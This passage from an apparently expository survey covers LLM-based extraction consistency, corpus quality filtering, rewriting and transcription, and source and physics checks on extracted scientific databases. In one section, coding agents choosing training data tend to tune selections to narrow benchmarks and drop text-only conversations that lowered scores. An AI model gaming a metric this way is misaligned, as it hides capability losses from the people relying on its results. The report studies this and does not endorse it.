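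Murin found that merging the two values removes 68.6% of the disagreements and raises the full model's advantage in consistency on a typical flag from about zero to 10 points. Murin hypothesizes that the schema itself creates the disagreement by requiring a distinction that the models do not make consistently. This explanation remains untested, because merging any two categories raises agreement to some extent, and Murin relabelled old answers instead of asking the models a simpler question.

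The study measures consistency, not accuracy, because nobody checked the answers against the summaries by hand. It also covers only one family of models and one hospital. Whatever the explanation, a three-valued database column filled partly by one of these models and partly by the other does not have a single meaning.

### How consistency falls with the number of records

A simple formula shows why small rates of inconsistency add up. If each extraction has an independent chance p of departing from the agreed label, the chance that all of T extractions keep to it is

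(1 − p)ᵀ

Zahn and colleagues apply this to Claude's 30% mismatch rate, which gives a 49% chance of full consistency after two extractions. They estimate that a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of allowed labels, brings the mismatch rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, the chance that every record uses the agreed label is 95% over 50 extractions, but falls to about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) over 1,000.

That is less serious than it sounds, because the expected number of departures is only one, and one stray label in a thousand rarely matters. The formula gives the probability of no departures at all, but most users care about the share of records affected.

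The assumption of independence also fails for most causes of drift. A revised prompt or a new model affects every later record, and a new format affects every document from that source. Suppose the 1,000 records come in ten batches of 100, and each batch has a 0.1% chance of departing as a whole. The expected number of departing records is still one, but the chance of full consistency is now 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. In the remaining 1% of cases, at least 100 records change together. The value of p isn't constant either, since a model replacement can raise it overnight from almost nothing to the 46 to 48% that Murin measured for the main reason for admission.

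### The indistinguishable fraction

A column can also lose its meaning because the schema leaves out a condition that the values depend on. Manoj and colleagues measure this with the indistinguishable fraction, Φ. They group records that match in every recorded field except the value, and count a group as conflicting if its largest value is more than 10% above its smallest. Then

Φ = (records in conflicting groups) / (all records)

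Here is an invented example with five critical temperatures from one paper on superconductors.

| Record | Material | Pressure (GPa) | Critical temperature (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 41 |
| 3 | A | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | A | 10 | 60 |
| 5 | B | 0 | 20 |

Records 1 and 2 match in every field, but their values differ by only 2.5%, so they do not conflict. Records 3 and 4 also match, but their values differ by 20%, so they conflict. Record 5 has no match. Two of the five records are in a conflicting group, so Φ is 0.4.

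Without the pressure column, the four records for material A would form one conflicting group, and Φ would rise to 0.8. Records 3 and 4 would both be correct if record 3 gave the temperature at which resistance reached zero and record 4 gave the temperature at which it began to fall. Adding a column for that convention would then separate them and bring Φ down to zero.

Φ for the database's 232 accepted electro-optic records was 0.39 when every recorded condition and provenance field counted, 0.47 when only temperature, strain, wavelength and whether the crystal was free to deform counted, and 0.72 when only temperature and strain counted. A model trained on records that omit a condition receives identical inputs with different answers, and no training method can recover that condition. Manoj and colleagues therefore regard missing context as the main limit on their database once wrong numbers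 are controlled.

A pipeline change can make this worse without altering any value. In one case, a merging step dropped the strain labels from 51 records. In another, an improved extractor added records from a paper on bismuth ferrite, which would have looked like progress in a count of records. But the new values came without the conditions that distinguished them, and the usable information from that paper fell to zero.

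Φ needs no gold standard, so a team can calculate it for every batch. A rise may mean the pipeline has stopped recording a condition. But each group contains records from only one paper, so Φ can't detect when two papers follow different conventions. It also falls whenever someone adds a field that splits the groups, even a useless one such as a row number. Manoj and colleagues recommend always reporting Φ with the list of fields used.

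### Required fields and invented values

Making a field required can also change what its column contains. If a document lacks the information, the extractor must either break the format or enter a value anyway.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested 13 models on questions that couldn't be answered from the input. In one test, the models had to describe the reaction to a social-media post that showed the number of replies but none of their text. They answered in free text, in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or an empty field, or in a form that required every field.

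| Model | Invented answers in free text | With an "insufficient evidence" option | With compulsory fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine small open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 provides the clearest evidence that the form itself can cause a model to invent answers. Most of the open-weight models already invented answers in free text, so the form could not make them much worse. Haiku scored zero with compulsory fields because it refused to fill in the form, and a refusal stops the program but is not a silent error.

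The type of field also mattered. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to summarise customer calls that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 cases it chose a mood from a closed list that had no "not stated" option, but it never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that none was available.

These inputs were artificial, but *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 558 real documents, including emails, receipts and job advertisements. The models were asked to list items such as requests or medicines. When a document contained nothing to list, they still listed something 34.9% of the time. This rate rose to 42.3% when the schema asked for at least one item, and to 82.4% when software blocked shorter lists. Allowing "N/A" lowered it to 30.0%.

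That remedy worked less well when the schema required three or five items and the document contained fewer. Enforcing the minimum produced lists with too many items in 90.1% of cases, and allowing "N/A" reduced this only to 51.0%. Most of the extra items were real text from the document. One model, for example, listed the closing words "Thanks, Alan" as a request. When the schema stated a minimum without enforcing it, 46.6% of the extra items passed a check for whether their text appeared in the source.

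Automatic retries can add to the problem. Many programs send a rejected answer back to the model with the error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with lists that were too short, the share of lists with too many items rose from 10% to 69% for one model and from 14% to 78% for another.

If a team makes a field required halfway through a project, the later batches will have no gaps. Some of the new values may be invented or irrelevant, even though coverage appears to have improved.

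### Defences and their limits

A controlled vocabulary prevents a dataset from using both "was_born_in" and "birth_place" for the same relation. It works only if someone can list the labels in advance, and it doesn't control how a model applies them. Murin's controlled vocabulary had 47 reasons for admission, and software rejected any other tag. Changing the model still changed the main reason assigned to nearly half of the patients.

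A "not stated" value gives the extractor a correct entry for missing information. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test for extraction systems, also separates fields that the extractor marked as empty from fields that it left out of its output, which helps distinguish invention from omission. But Usman's results show that some models ignore a "not stated" value, and Murin's show that when it is used varies with the model and prompt. Murin suggests merging "no" and "not documented" where users don't need the distinction, and using a separate field for it where they do.

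Pinning the model version removes one source of change for as long as the provider keeps that version available. *Auditing a Moving Target* found no stated notice period for Google's stable versions and documents changes in how OpenAI serves an unchanged model. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model named in a company's documentation may not be the one in use. A model name stored with a record may therefore not identify the model that produced the record. Running a downloaded model avoids this, but the team then has to maintain it.

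Teams can test for drift by keeping a frozen set of documents and processing it again after every change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running LLM systems safely, defines a suitable measure:

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

D is the probability that the old and new versions give different outcomes for the same input x. Murin's change of model gives a D of about 0.47 for the main reason for admission. A value above zero is not necessarily bad, because the new version may be better, but a person should inspect the documents where the two versions differ. The comparison has to cover the fields' values, because checking only whether each field is filled would miss a change from one label to another.

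Some differences appear even when nothing has changed. Barali and Paudel sent identical prompts twice and found that whether a list had too many items differed between the two runs for up to 3% of prompts on their own hardware and up to 8% on a hosted service. A team should therefore run the old version twice to measure its normal variation. A small set can also miss a rare change. If a change affects 1% of documents, there is a 5% chance that 300 randomly chosen ones include none of them (0.99³⁰⁰). A frozen set cannot reveal a change in the source, because its documents never change.

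Comparing new batches with old ones covers that gap. A team can track the share of empty fields, the share of each label and the spread of the numbers, and investigate when one of them jumps. A sudden rise in empty fields would reveal a format change like the one in Mustafa's test. But these comparisons miss changes that cancel out. If ten of 100 patients move from "infection" to "other" and ten different patients move the other way, the shares stay the same although 20 records have changed. The comparisons also flag real changes, such as an influenza season. To distinguish real changes from schema drift, a team can process the same recent documents with both the old and the new version, if the old one is still available.

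## How models filter and rewrite the text that later models train on

A record in a text corpus is usually a whole web page, so curation is mainly a matter of deciding which pages to include. Language models now help make that decision. They also rewrite pages that are too low in quality to keep unchanged and transcribe scanned pages into text.

### How a quality filter works

Most pipelines begin with simple rules. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes how rules on length, repetition, symbols and language reduced 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to 38.7 billion. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) lists the thresholds for another corpus. The first rule rejects pages with fewer than 50 words, and a later one rejects pages that score below 0.6 on a test for English or contain more than ten words from a list of obscene terms. Pages that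 look like mathematics or code skip the later rule, presumably because they contain little ordinary prose.

A model then judges the quality of the remaining text. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from the web corpus FineWeb. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes how it works. Llama 3 70B rates educational value from 0 to 5, and a small classifier with 110 million parameters imitates its scores, as in the Japanese project described earlier. The filter keeps pages that reach a threshold, usually 3.

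Errors can enter at each step, starting with the large model's scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and the raters' scores averaged 0.77 points below the large model's. That is a large gap when the cut-off is 3 out of 5, but it may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers had picked pages on which the classifier reacted strongly to a change of style.

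A classifier trained on an LLM's labels adds its own mistakes to the LLM's. For *Gaperon* (2025), a family of French and English models, an LLM labelled 250,000 pages from each of two corpora, and the classifier trained on those labels reached an F1 of 75%. This score measures how well the classifier imitates the LLM, not how well it recognises good text. Of 4.7 trillion English tokens, only the 1.9 trillion that the classifier labelled "high" went forward.

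FineWeb-Edu's classifier also processes only 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of print. Text beyond that limit affects a document's score only if the team scores the document in pieces and averages the scores.

A page can score high for educational value and still be inaccurate, since a clear explanation can be wrong. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes a filter that also scores factual accuracy and keeps only pages above the median for accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. But the scores come from a four-billion-parameter model that reads each page without consulting any other source.

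A filter can therefore keep a bad page, which someone reading the corpus may come across, or drop a good one, which that reader won't see.

### An example of a selection error

Suppose a corpus has a million pages and 1% of them, 10,000 pages, are in a regional dialect. A filter keeps 40% of the dialect pages and 80% of the others. That leaves 4,000 dialect pages and 792,000 others, so the dialect's share falls from 1% to 0.5%. In general, if a group has share s, and the filter keeps a fraction k₁ of the group and k₂ of everything else, the new share is

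s′ = s·k₁ / (s·k₁ + (1 − s)·k₂)

For a small group, this is close to s multiplied by k₁/k₂. A second filter with the same preferences would halve the share again, to about 0.25%. The share alone doesn't show how much text was removed. A stricter filter that kept 5% of the dialect pages and 10% of the others would also leave a share of 0.5%, but only 500 dialect pages would remain.

A reviewer who reads a sample of the remaining pages will find only good text, and the overall share of pages kept, 79.6%, looks unremarkable. To find the error, the team has to compare how often the filter keeps each kind of text, which requires saved copies of the rejected pages or their scores.

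### Which text the filters drop

The clearest measurements concern how filters treat dialects. The oldest of these evaluated a word list rather than a model. The makers of C4, an early web corpus, removed every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that this removed 42% of the documents that software classified as African American English and 32% of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classified as White-aligned English.

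Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted documents in African American Language in 12 corpora. Their counts for C4 with and without the word list imply that the list removed 37% of these documents, compared with 8% of all documents. They also found that about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb were in African American Language, compared with 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. When they tested 16 filters, most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, particularly among social media posts and song lyrics.

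The absolute numbers are unreliable, though. Native speakers checked a sample of the flagged C4 texts and found features of the dialect in only 23 to 45% of them, depending on the software's confidence score. The share was lowest among the texts with the highest scores. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a quality filter should remove. Some of the thirtyfold drop between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu may therefore be correct filtering.

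Subject matter also affects the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz used FineWeb-Edu's classifier to score 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas. Science scored among the highest, and a fixed threshold of 3 or 4 over-represented some areas. An educational filter is meant to favor some subjects, so this is an error only when a team needs a low-scoring subject and doesn't know the filter has reduced its share. Comparable figures for individual websites or publishers are hard to find.

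### Do filters favour machine-written text?

More of the web is now machine-written, so a filter's preference for such text would have a growing effect. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) searched Common Crawl for websites whose text comes mostly from LLMs. These made up 2.0% of the sites first archived in the second half of 2022 and 20.9% of those first archived in the first half of 2026. Both figures are lower bounds, because the free detector used in the study missed every test site written by GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector recognised all the new machine-written sites it was tried on. But a team that used it to exclude machine-written pages would pay over $100,000 to check 100,000 sites, compared with about $300 with the free one.

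There are good reasons to expect filters to prefer machine-written text. Some teams train their filters on machine-written examples. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a classifier trained on 200,000 examples of good text, 190,000 of them from a dataset written by the LLM Mixtral. Other filters use perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a study of search, found that LLM-written passages had lower perplexity than human ones in all 12 collections it tested. A filter that keeps the most predictable text would therefore tend to favour LLM-written passages.

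The main experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz comes closest to a direct test. They had an LLM rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from rejected to accepted at a threshold of 3. But the rewrites were also tidier, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of machine authorship from the effect of better organisation. A better-organised page may also be more educational, in which case the higher score is deserved.

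In *It's All Training* (2026), FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored a synthetic corpus highest of six. The sample was only 100 documents from each corpus, and the corpora differ in subject as well as authorship, so authorship may not explain the higher score.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019, and LLM-written comments on the same videos, through a series of standard filters. The human comments and the most varied machine-written set kept the most text. Less varied sets lost more, which makes sense because several of the filters remove near-duplicates. A proper test would compare human and machine-written pages of the same subject, length and quality, but no good test of this kind seems to exist for the widely used quality classifiers.

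### Rewriting

Strict filters discard up to 99% of the web pages a team collects, so developers try to recover some of them. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite pages that had passed simple rule-based filters. The model identified each page's purpose, then wrote an improved version. The team kept the 10% of new versions that a classifier scored highest and mixed them with ordinary filtered pages. About 82% of the added text came from pages that the quality filter would have discarded.

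A model might rewrite the forum post "I think the dose was 5 mg, but check the label" as "The recommended dose is 5 mg." The number is unchanged, but the writer's doubt is gone, and the sentence now reads like a line from a reference book. A rewrite can also add facts. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately used the LLM's knowledge to fill out thin pages, so some statements in the new text may come from the model rather than the page.

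Such changes are hard to notice because the original usually does not appear beside the rewrite in the training data. The filter applied after rewriting does little to catch them, since classifiers of this kind tend to give high scores to clear, explanatory writing. A page full of mistakes can fail the filter, then pass with the same mistakes after a model rewrites it in better prose.

Some systems rewrite more selectively. In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide whether to drop, keep or clean each passage of up to 1,024 tokens. Cleaning can mean deleting advertisements, repairing a broken table or adding an explanation. To prepare the training examples, a much larger model checked each rewritten passage against the original for invented facts and lost information. The team retried each failed rewrite up to five times and removed rewriting steps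 that kept failing. This should teach the small model to avoid risky rewrites, but the larger model does not check every passage of the final corpus. It may also make the same mistakes as the rewriting model.

There seems to be no good measurement of how often rewriting changes facts in practice. Developers mostly judge rewritten text by how well a model performs after training on it. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across research on generated data, where direct inspection of the data is much less developed. Measuring the error rate would require people to compare a random sample of rewrites with their originals, claim by claim.

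### Transcription

Many books, reports and older papers exist only as page images. Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, can transcribe them into paragraphs, headings and tables.

Older character-recognition software often turns a blurred word into a nonsense string, which a spelling check or a rule about symbols can catch. A vision-language model generates text that is likely given both the image and the words so far, so a blurred word may come out as a real word that fits the sentence. The model may also skip a footnote, merge two columns or replace an old spelling with a modern one. The result reads well and passes a quality filter. Someone would have to compare the text with the scan to notice the error, and teams automate transcription to avoid that work.

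There is much less evidence here than for filtering. The chemical reaction diagrams discussed earlier are far harder to read than printed prose, so results on them are a poor guide to ordinary pages. Test scores on chosen pages also do not give the error rate of a whole corpus, which depends on its mix of scans, languages and layouts.

### What model-based curation gains

Teams accept these risks because curated data usually produces better models for the same amount of computing. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion tokens chosen by an LLM-based filter did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random selection. The Gaperon team trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. The two most selective datasets, one of them FineWeb-Edu, produced better models than the others, including the unfiltered text.

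For code, rewriting seems to help more than filtering. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025), removing programs that an LLM scored low improved results by less than one point over a simpler automatic check. Rewriting the programs took 22% more compute than scoring them but improved results much more.

Nguyen and colleagues also report larger gains for larger models. They measure performance by the average score on 22 tests, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfect answers get 100.

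| Model size | Filtered web text | Filtered plus rewritten text | Filtered text from twice as many pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 28.9 | 29.9 | 29.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.2 | 37.5 | 36.9 |
| 7 billion | 42.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 |

Adding rewritten text helped at least as much as doubling the supply of web pages, but the result depended on the proportions. The middle model scored 37.5 with a 60:40 mix of original and rewritten text, but only 36.4 with an equal mix. Rewritten text alone did worse than filtered web text at both sizes where the team tried it. Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern and suspect that text written entirely by a model lacks the variety of the web.

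These gains do not show that the filters select what their makers have in mind. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers that learn to tell a small set of good examples from ordinary web text. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding x among the good examples and on the web. Suppose one kind of text makes up 10% of the good examples and 10% of the web. Its score is 0.5. Another kind makes up only 2% of the good examples but 0.1% of the web, and its score is 0.95. The classifier thus prefers text that is unusual on the web over text that is typical of the good examples.

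Their experiments were consistent with this. Stricter filtering generally improved answers to test questions, but for most sets of good examples it eventually made the models worse at predicting those same examples. They conclude that the filters work mainly by removing noise. Removing noise is useful, but higher test scores are therefore weak evidence about what else the filter has removed.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) questions whether filtering will stay worthwhile. In its experiments, poor text hurt models trained with little computing, but this harm disappeared in larger models trained for longer. Mohri predicts that with enough computing, no existing filter will beat unfiltered Common Crawl. If that holds for the largest models, their developers could avoid selection errors by not filtering, without losing performance. But the prediction extrapolates from smaller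 experiments, and most teams have limited computing.

### Agents that choose the data

Agents can also design the selection method. Kang and colleagues gave coding agents a pool of 665,000 examples that combine images with instructions and answers. The agents had to choose 10,000 for training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. An agent had ten attempts per session. After each one, the system trained the model and returned its scores on eight tests, and the agent could revise its choice. The session's result was the highest average score among the attempts.

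| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 random examples, average of ten runs | 31.9 |
| 10,000 random examples, best of ten runs | 32.5 |
| 10,000 chosen by two published methods | 33.2 and 33.3 |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code with Opus 4.7, average of sessions | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

The agent achieved 59% of the gain from the full pool with 1.5% of the data. Because it kept the best of ten attempts, it should be compared with the best of ten random selections, which it beat by 1.2 points. Other agents scored between 32.8 and 33.3. The agents also ran the experiments reliably and caused fewer than ten crashes in over 500 attempts.

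The agents were less good at research. In most attempts, they changed the proportions of the sources, a length limit or the random seed, and gave vague reasons such as increasing diversity. Giving them a list of other strategies to consider did not raise the best score. When Kang and colleagues required Claude Code to adapt a published method at every attempt, its best score rose from 34.0 to 34.9, but its average across sessions rose only to 34.0. The best-scoring method selected examples that were difficult for the model and removed the most difficult ones, which were likely to be faulty.

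In one session, an agent's first selection left out all the text-only conversations. When the agent later added 500 of them, the score was a point below its best so far, so it discarded that version. All eight tests measure skills that combine images and language, so they might not reveal a loss of ability in ordinary conversation. Kang and colleagues warn that agents may remove under-represented examples or tune the data to narrow tests, and recommend that people or separate programs review the selected datasets.

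AutoData, the system built by Meng and colleagues, works on a larger scale. It selects 14.4 million documents from ClimbMix, a web corpus of 553 million that earlier filters had already cleaned. The agent writes a selection program, and the system trains a small model of 125 million parameters on a sample of the chosen documents, repeating the training four times to reduce the effect of chance. In separate searches, the agent either maximised the model's average score on 22 tests or minimised the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text. Three LLMs produced 1,200 candidate programs in total.

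The best program for predicting text takes a third of its documents at random. It chooses the rest by variety of wording, perplexity, length and characters per token, none of which measures whether a document is true. Low perplexity counts for more when the wording is varied, which stops repetitive boilerplate from ranking highest.

The improvements were small. For the 125-million-parameter model, the program achieved 0.9475 bits per byte, compared with 0.9484 for random selection. At 1.3 billion parameters, random selection was slightly better, at 0.7055 against the program's 0.7065. The program optimised for the 22 tests raised the largest model's score from 26.1 to 27.3, but none of the gains on these tests was statistically significant.

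AutoData beat several human-designed filters by wider margins, including one that scored 0.9954 bits per byte on the smallest model. But the unseen text came from ClimbMix, so a random sample of ClimbMix resembles it, and any filter that changes the mix of text starts at a disadvantage. On the 22 tests, which do not have this problem, the filter that scored 0.9954 did about as well as random selection on the smallest model and worse on the larger ones.

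In a further experiment, Meng and colleagues gave the agent an LLM's count of the false claims and reasoning errors in each document. The best result was 0.9502 bits per byte, compared with 0.9504 when the agent could use only perplexity. Random selection varied by about 0.0008 from run to run, so the difference could be due to chance. If removing documents with false claims hardly changes the score, an agent that optimises the score will have little reason to remove them.

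## Checks against the source text and against known rules

False statements in a dataset barely change test scores, so curators also check the records themselves. The simplest checks compare a record with its source, with a known rule such as a law of physics, or with other reports of the same quantity. Ordinary programs can run these checks without a language model, and they give the same result every time. These checks suit scientific databases better than text corpora, because a web page seldom comes with a source or an equation to test it against.

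### Finding the value in the source

In a verbatim check, the extractor has to supply a quotation with each value, and a program rejects the value if it can't find the quotation in the paper. Manoj and colleagues call this the cheapest defence against invented values.

Exact matching fails on trivial differences, so Lu's program first standardizes the quotation and the paper, for example by unifying dashes and letter case and rejoining words split across two lines. It applies a stricter test to quotations under 24 characters, because a phrase like "Tc 200 K" could match any paper that prints that number. Shabih and colleagues search for the number instead of a quotation. A solar-cell efficiency of 21.3% passes if the PDF contains "21.3", "21%" or "0.213". This allows for different ways of writing a number, but "21%" may also occur in an unrelated sentence.

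The share of quotations that match the source depends heavily on the model. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of answers to veterinary questions, 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched exactly, compared with 42% of Mistral Small 4's. Most of the mismatches were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases, so a strict check would have rejected much sound evidence. Tables and graphs also cause mismatches. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), 7.7% of the quotations an LLM gave for facts from climate papers failed a text match, but the rate was 1.4% when its readings of tables and figures were excluded.

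A record can be wrong even when its quotation matches the source text. Sharma (2026), in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, used a small model to extract the settings of computer simulations from papers on two-dimensional materials. Each setting needed a quotation that matched the paper, in full or for at least six consecutive words, and each number had to appear in the text. Precision was 95.7%, but a correct quotation filed under the wrong setting would pass these checks. Recall was 67.3%. When the system reported that a paper did not give a setting, it was right at most 47% of the time.

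Models can also quote a text correctly but misjudge what it means. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a test of three AI tools on 102 articles that use the weather term "Spanish plume". Two tools quoted the articles exactly, and the third altered seven of its 101 quotations. But all three were unreliable at judging how an article used the term, and they overstated how much of the literature discussed it in depth.

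A claim can be sound even when the quotation attached to it is the wrong one. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines medical claims that were only partly supported by their quotations. In 87 to 98% of these cases, depending on the model, an LLM found text supporting the rest of the claim elsewhere in the guidelines that the model had read. *TASCopilot* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts from papers on neutron experiments. The system locates the quotation, and a person judges whether it supports the extracted value.

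Checking that a quotation appears word for word in the source doesn't show that the source is right. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) describes a database of 5.5 million records on the traits of plants and animals. The pipeline's verbatim check rejected about one million of the 6.8 million values an LLM proposed. However, the values came from species descriptions written by another LLM. If a description wrongly called a toxic plant harmless, the first LLM could quote it exactly and the record would pass. A later test of the finished database found an exact match for only 90% of the stored quotations, although the check was supposed to require one for every quotation.

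### The superconductor database

For Lu's database, an LLM read papers on superconductors and extracted each material's critical temperature and up to nine other properties. Lu checks the extracted data with five "gates", one of which is a verbatim check.

| Gate | Rule | Field values rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim evidence | The paper must contain the quoted evidence | 644,438 |
| Material | The text around the value must name the material | 13,121 |
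| Origin | The wording must not describe a calculation | 1,693 |
| Plausibility | The temperature must be possible for that family of materials | Works on whole records |
| Agreement | Values from different papers are compared, and close ones merged | Works on whole records |

Not all of the 659,252 rejected field values are misreadings. Lu attributes most of those in the first row to properties that the papers never reported. The second row is more informative because those critical temperatures were in the paper, but the text did not link them to the material. Superconductor papers often compare several compounds in one paragraph, and in one such case the pipeline assigned magnesium diboride's critical temperature of 39 K to a copper-based compound.

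The LLM proposed 19,576 records from the collection's 26,210 papers. In 8,076 of those records, the named material is not a superconductor, an error Lu considers typical of a model reading a reference list. After further records were rejected and duplicates were merged, 3,137 records remained, covering 1,371 compositions.

Some prominent errors got through. A single layer of iron selenide on a certain base becomes superconducting at 109 K, while the bulk material does so near 8 K. Lu cites confusing the two as an example of an error that the material gate prevents, but the database lists 109 K for the bulk material, the highest value for any iron-based superconductor. The entry meets the gate's rule because the source sentence contains both the number and the name. The highest value for a copper-based superconductor, 175 K, is also wrong. It comes from a theoretical scaling result, "Tc =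 0.15 corresponds to about 175 K", and passed the plausibility gate because it is below the 200 K limit for that family.

### The audit of the surviving records

Lu sampled 500 of the surviving records in proportion to the families and temperature ranges in the database. Two LLMs that had not taken part in the extraction then read the full text of each source paper. They judged whether the recorded value was in the text, whether the text was about the right material, and whether the value was a measurement or a calculation.

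The first judge found the value in 484 cases and confirmed both value and material in 467, or 93.4%. The second confirmed both in 91.8%. Lu read the 33 records that the first judge had rejected. In 16 of them the judge could not find the stored value, often because a number in the text meant something else:

- The database lists copper hydride at 40 K, but the paper gives a temperature above 40 K.
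- It lists iron selenide at 6.5 K, from a sentence saying that the films were not superconducting down to 6.5 K.
- It lists niobium at 0.55 K, which was the value for a junction containing niobium.

In the other 17 cases, the value was in the text, but the judge did not accept that the text was about the named material.

The 93.4% is the share of records that a model approved. Both judges were DeepSeek models, and they disagreed on whether to accept 20 of the records. They were also given the same converted text as the extractor, so they could not detect a digit that the conversion had changed. Lu does not report a full manual check of the 467 accepted records.

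The first judge classified 38 of the 500 values as calculations. The database had marked 23 of these correctly and stored the other 15, mentioned earlier, as measurements. At that rate, the whole database would contain about 94 such records.

The origin gate missed these 15 because it relies on nearby wording. When a sentence mentions both calculated and measured values, the gate treats the extracted value as measured, which explains two of the 15. A table of predicted structures may have no wording that indicates where its values came from, and the database then keeps whatever origin the extractor assigned.

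Calculated values are concentrated at the highest temperatures mainly because of hydrides, which are compounds rich in hydrogen. Theorists have predicted critical temperatures above 200 K for many hydrides, and papers often quote these predictions beside measured values. The database marks 36% of the 158 hydride records above 100 K as predictions, compared with 2% of the 125 records for copper-based materials in that range. Lu's merging rule also drops a prediction when the database has a measurement of the same compound, so the remaining predictions are mostly for compounds with no measurement. Four of the five records above 290 K are calculations.

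### Units, limits and equations

Some rules can reject a value without reference data. A program can check that a unit fits the property, that a percentage of drug released is not above 100, or that a battery material does not store more charge than its chemistry allows. Crystal symmetry forces some coefficients to be zero, so if a paper seems to report a nonzero value for one of them, the extractor has probably misread the label. In the electro-optic production run described earlier, five checks that needed no reference data and one equation together caught 21 of the 30 wrong values that had passed the pipeline's own rules. They also flagged five correct values.

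Equations can reveal errors in values that look normal on their own. For an ordinary solar cell under standard light,

efficiency (%) = current density × voltage × fill factor / 100

with the current density in milliamperes per square centimetre, the voltage in volts and the fill factor, a measure of how well the cell delivers its power, in per cent. Suppose a cell has a current density of 25, a voltage of 1.10 and a fill factor of 80. Its efficiency is 22.0%. If the extractor takes a voltage of 1.15 from a neighbouring cell, the equation gives 23.0%. Shabih and colleagues discard a record when the two efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 points, so this one would go. If all four numbers came from the neighbouring cell, the record would pass.

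In the comparison, 99.6% of the LLM-extracted records satisfied the equation, compared with 82.2% of the manually entered records. This does not show that the LLM was more accurate, because the pipeline had already removed LLM records that failed the test, and many of the manual entries were averages over several cells, which need not satisfy the equation.

Measured values have uncertainties, so an equation rarely holds exactly. Manoj and colleagues use a physics residual to decide whether a mismatch is too large:

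z = g(v) / σ_g

Here v is a set of related values, and g(v) is an expression that equals zero when all of them are correct. The uncertainty of that expression, σ_g, follows from the uncertainties σ_k of the individual values:

σ_g² = Σ (∂g/∂v_k)² σ_k²

If z is above 3 or below −3, at least one of the values is probably wrong.

For example, one of the values stored ten times too small in the electro-optic database is a piezoelectric coefficient d of potassium niobate, recorded as 10.73 pm/V. It should satisfy e = 2dc, where e is a stress coefficient and c is a stiffness of the same crystal. The extracted values were e = 5.16 coulombs per square metre and c = 25 gigapascals, so d should be e/(2c), or about 103 pm/V. The difference g = d − e/(2c) is then −92 pm/V, and with an assumed uncertainty of 10 pm/V, z would be about −9. The stored value is too small by a factor of 9.6, which is close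 enough to ten to suggest a unit error and how to repair it.

Manoj and colleagues then tested 16 equations on complete published data for two crystals. All 16 held, with every z within 0.17 of zero. They introduced ten realistic errors one at a time, and eight pushed at least one z beyond 3. The other two, a 10% error and a number taken from a neighbouring table cell, had too little effect to stand out from the uncertainty. A unit error like the one in the example gave a z of 15.2. The pattern of failures also helped to locate the error, since one wrong coefficient broke exactly the four equations that contained it.

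These conditions were favourable because the original researchers had fitted the published values to be consistent with one another. Many papers don't report enough related quantities to form an equation. In the production run, two similar unit errors went undetected because the stiffness values were missing or mislabelled.

### Agreement between papers

When several papers report the same quantity, a program can look for the value that disagrees with the rest. Manoj and colleagues compare values on a logarithmic scale, where an error by a factor of ten always has the same size, and give each one an outlier score:

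zᵢ = 0.6745 (yᵢ − ỹ) / max(MAD, δ₀)

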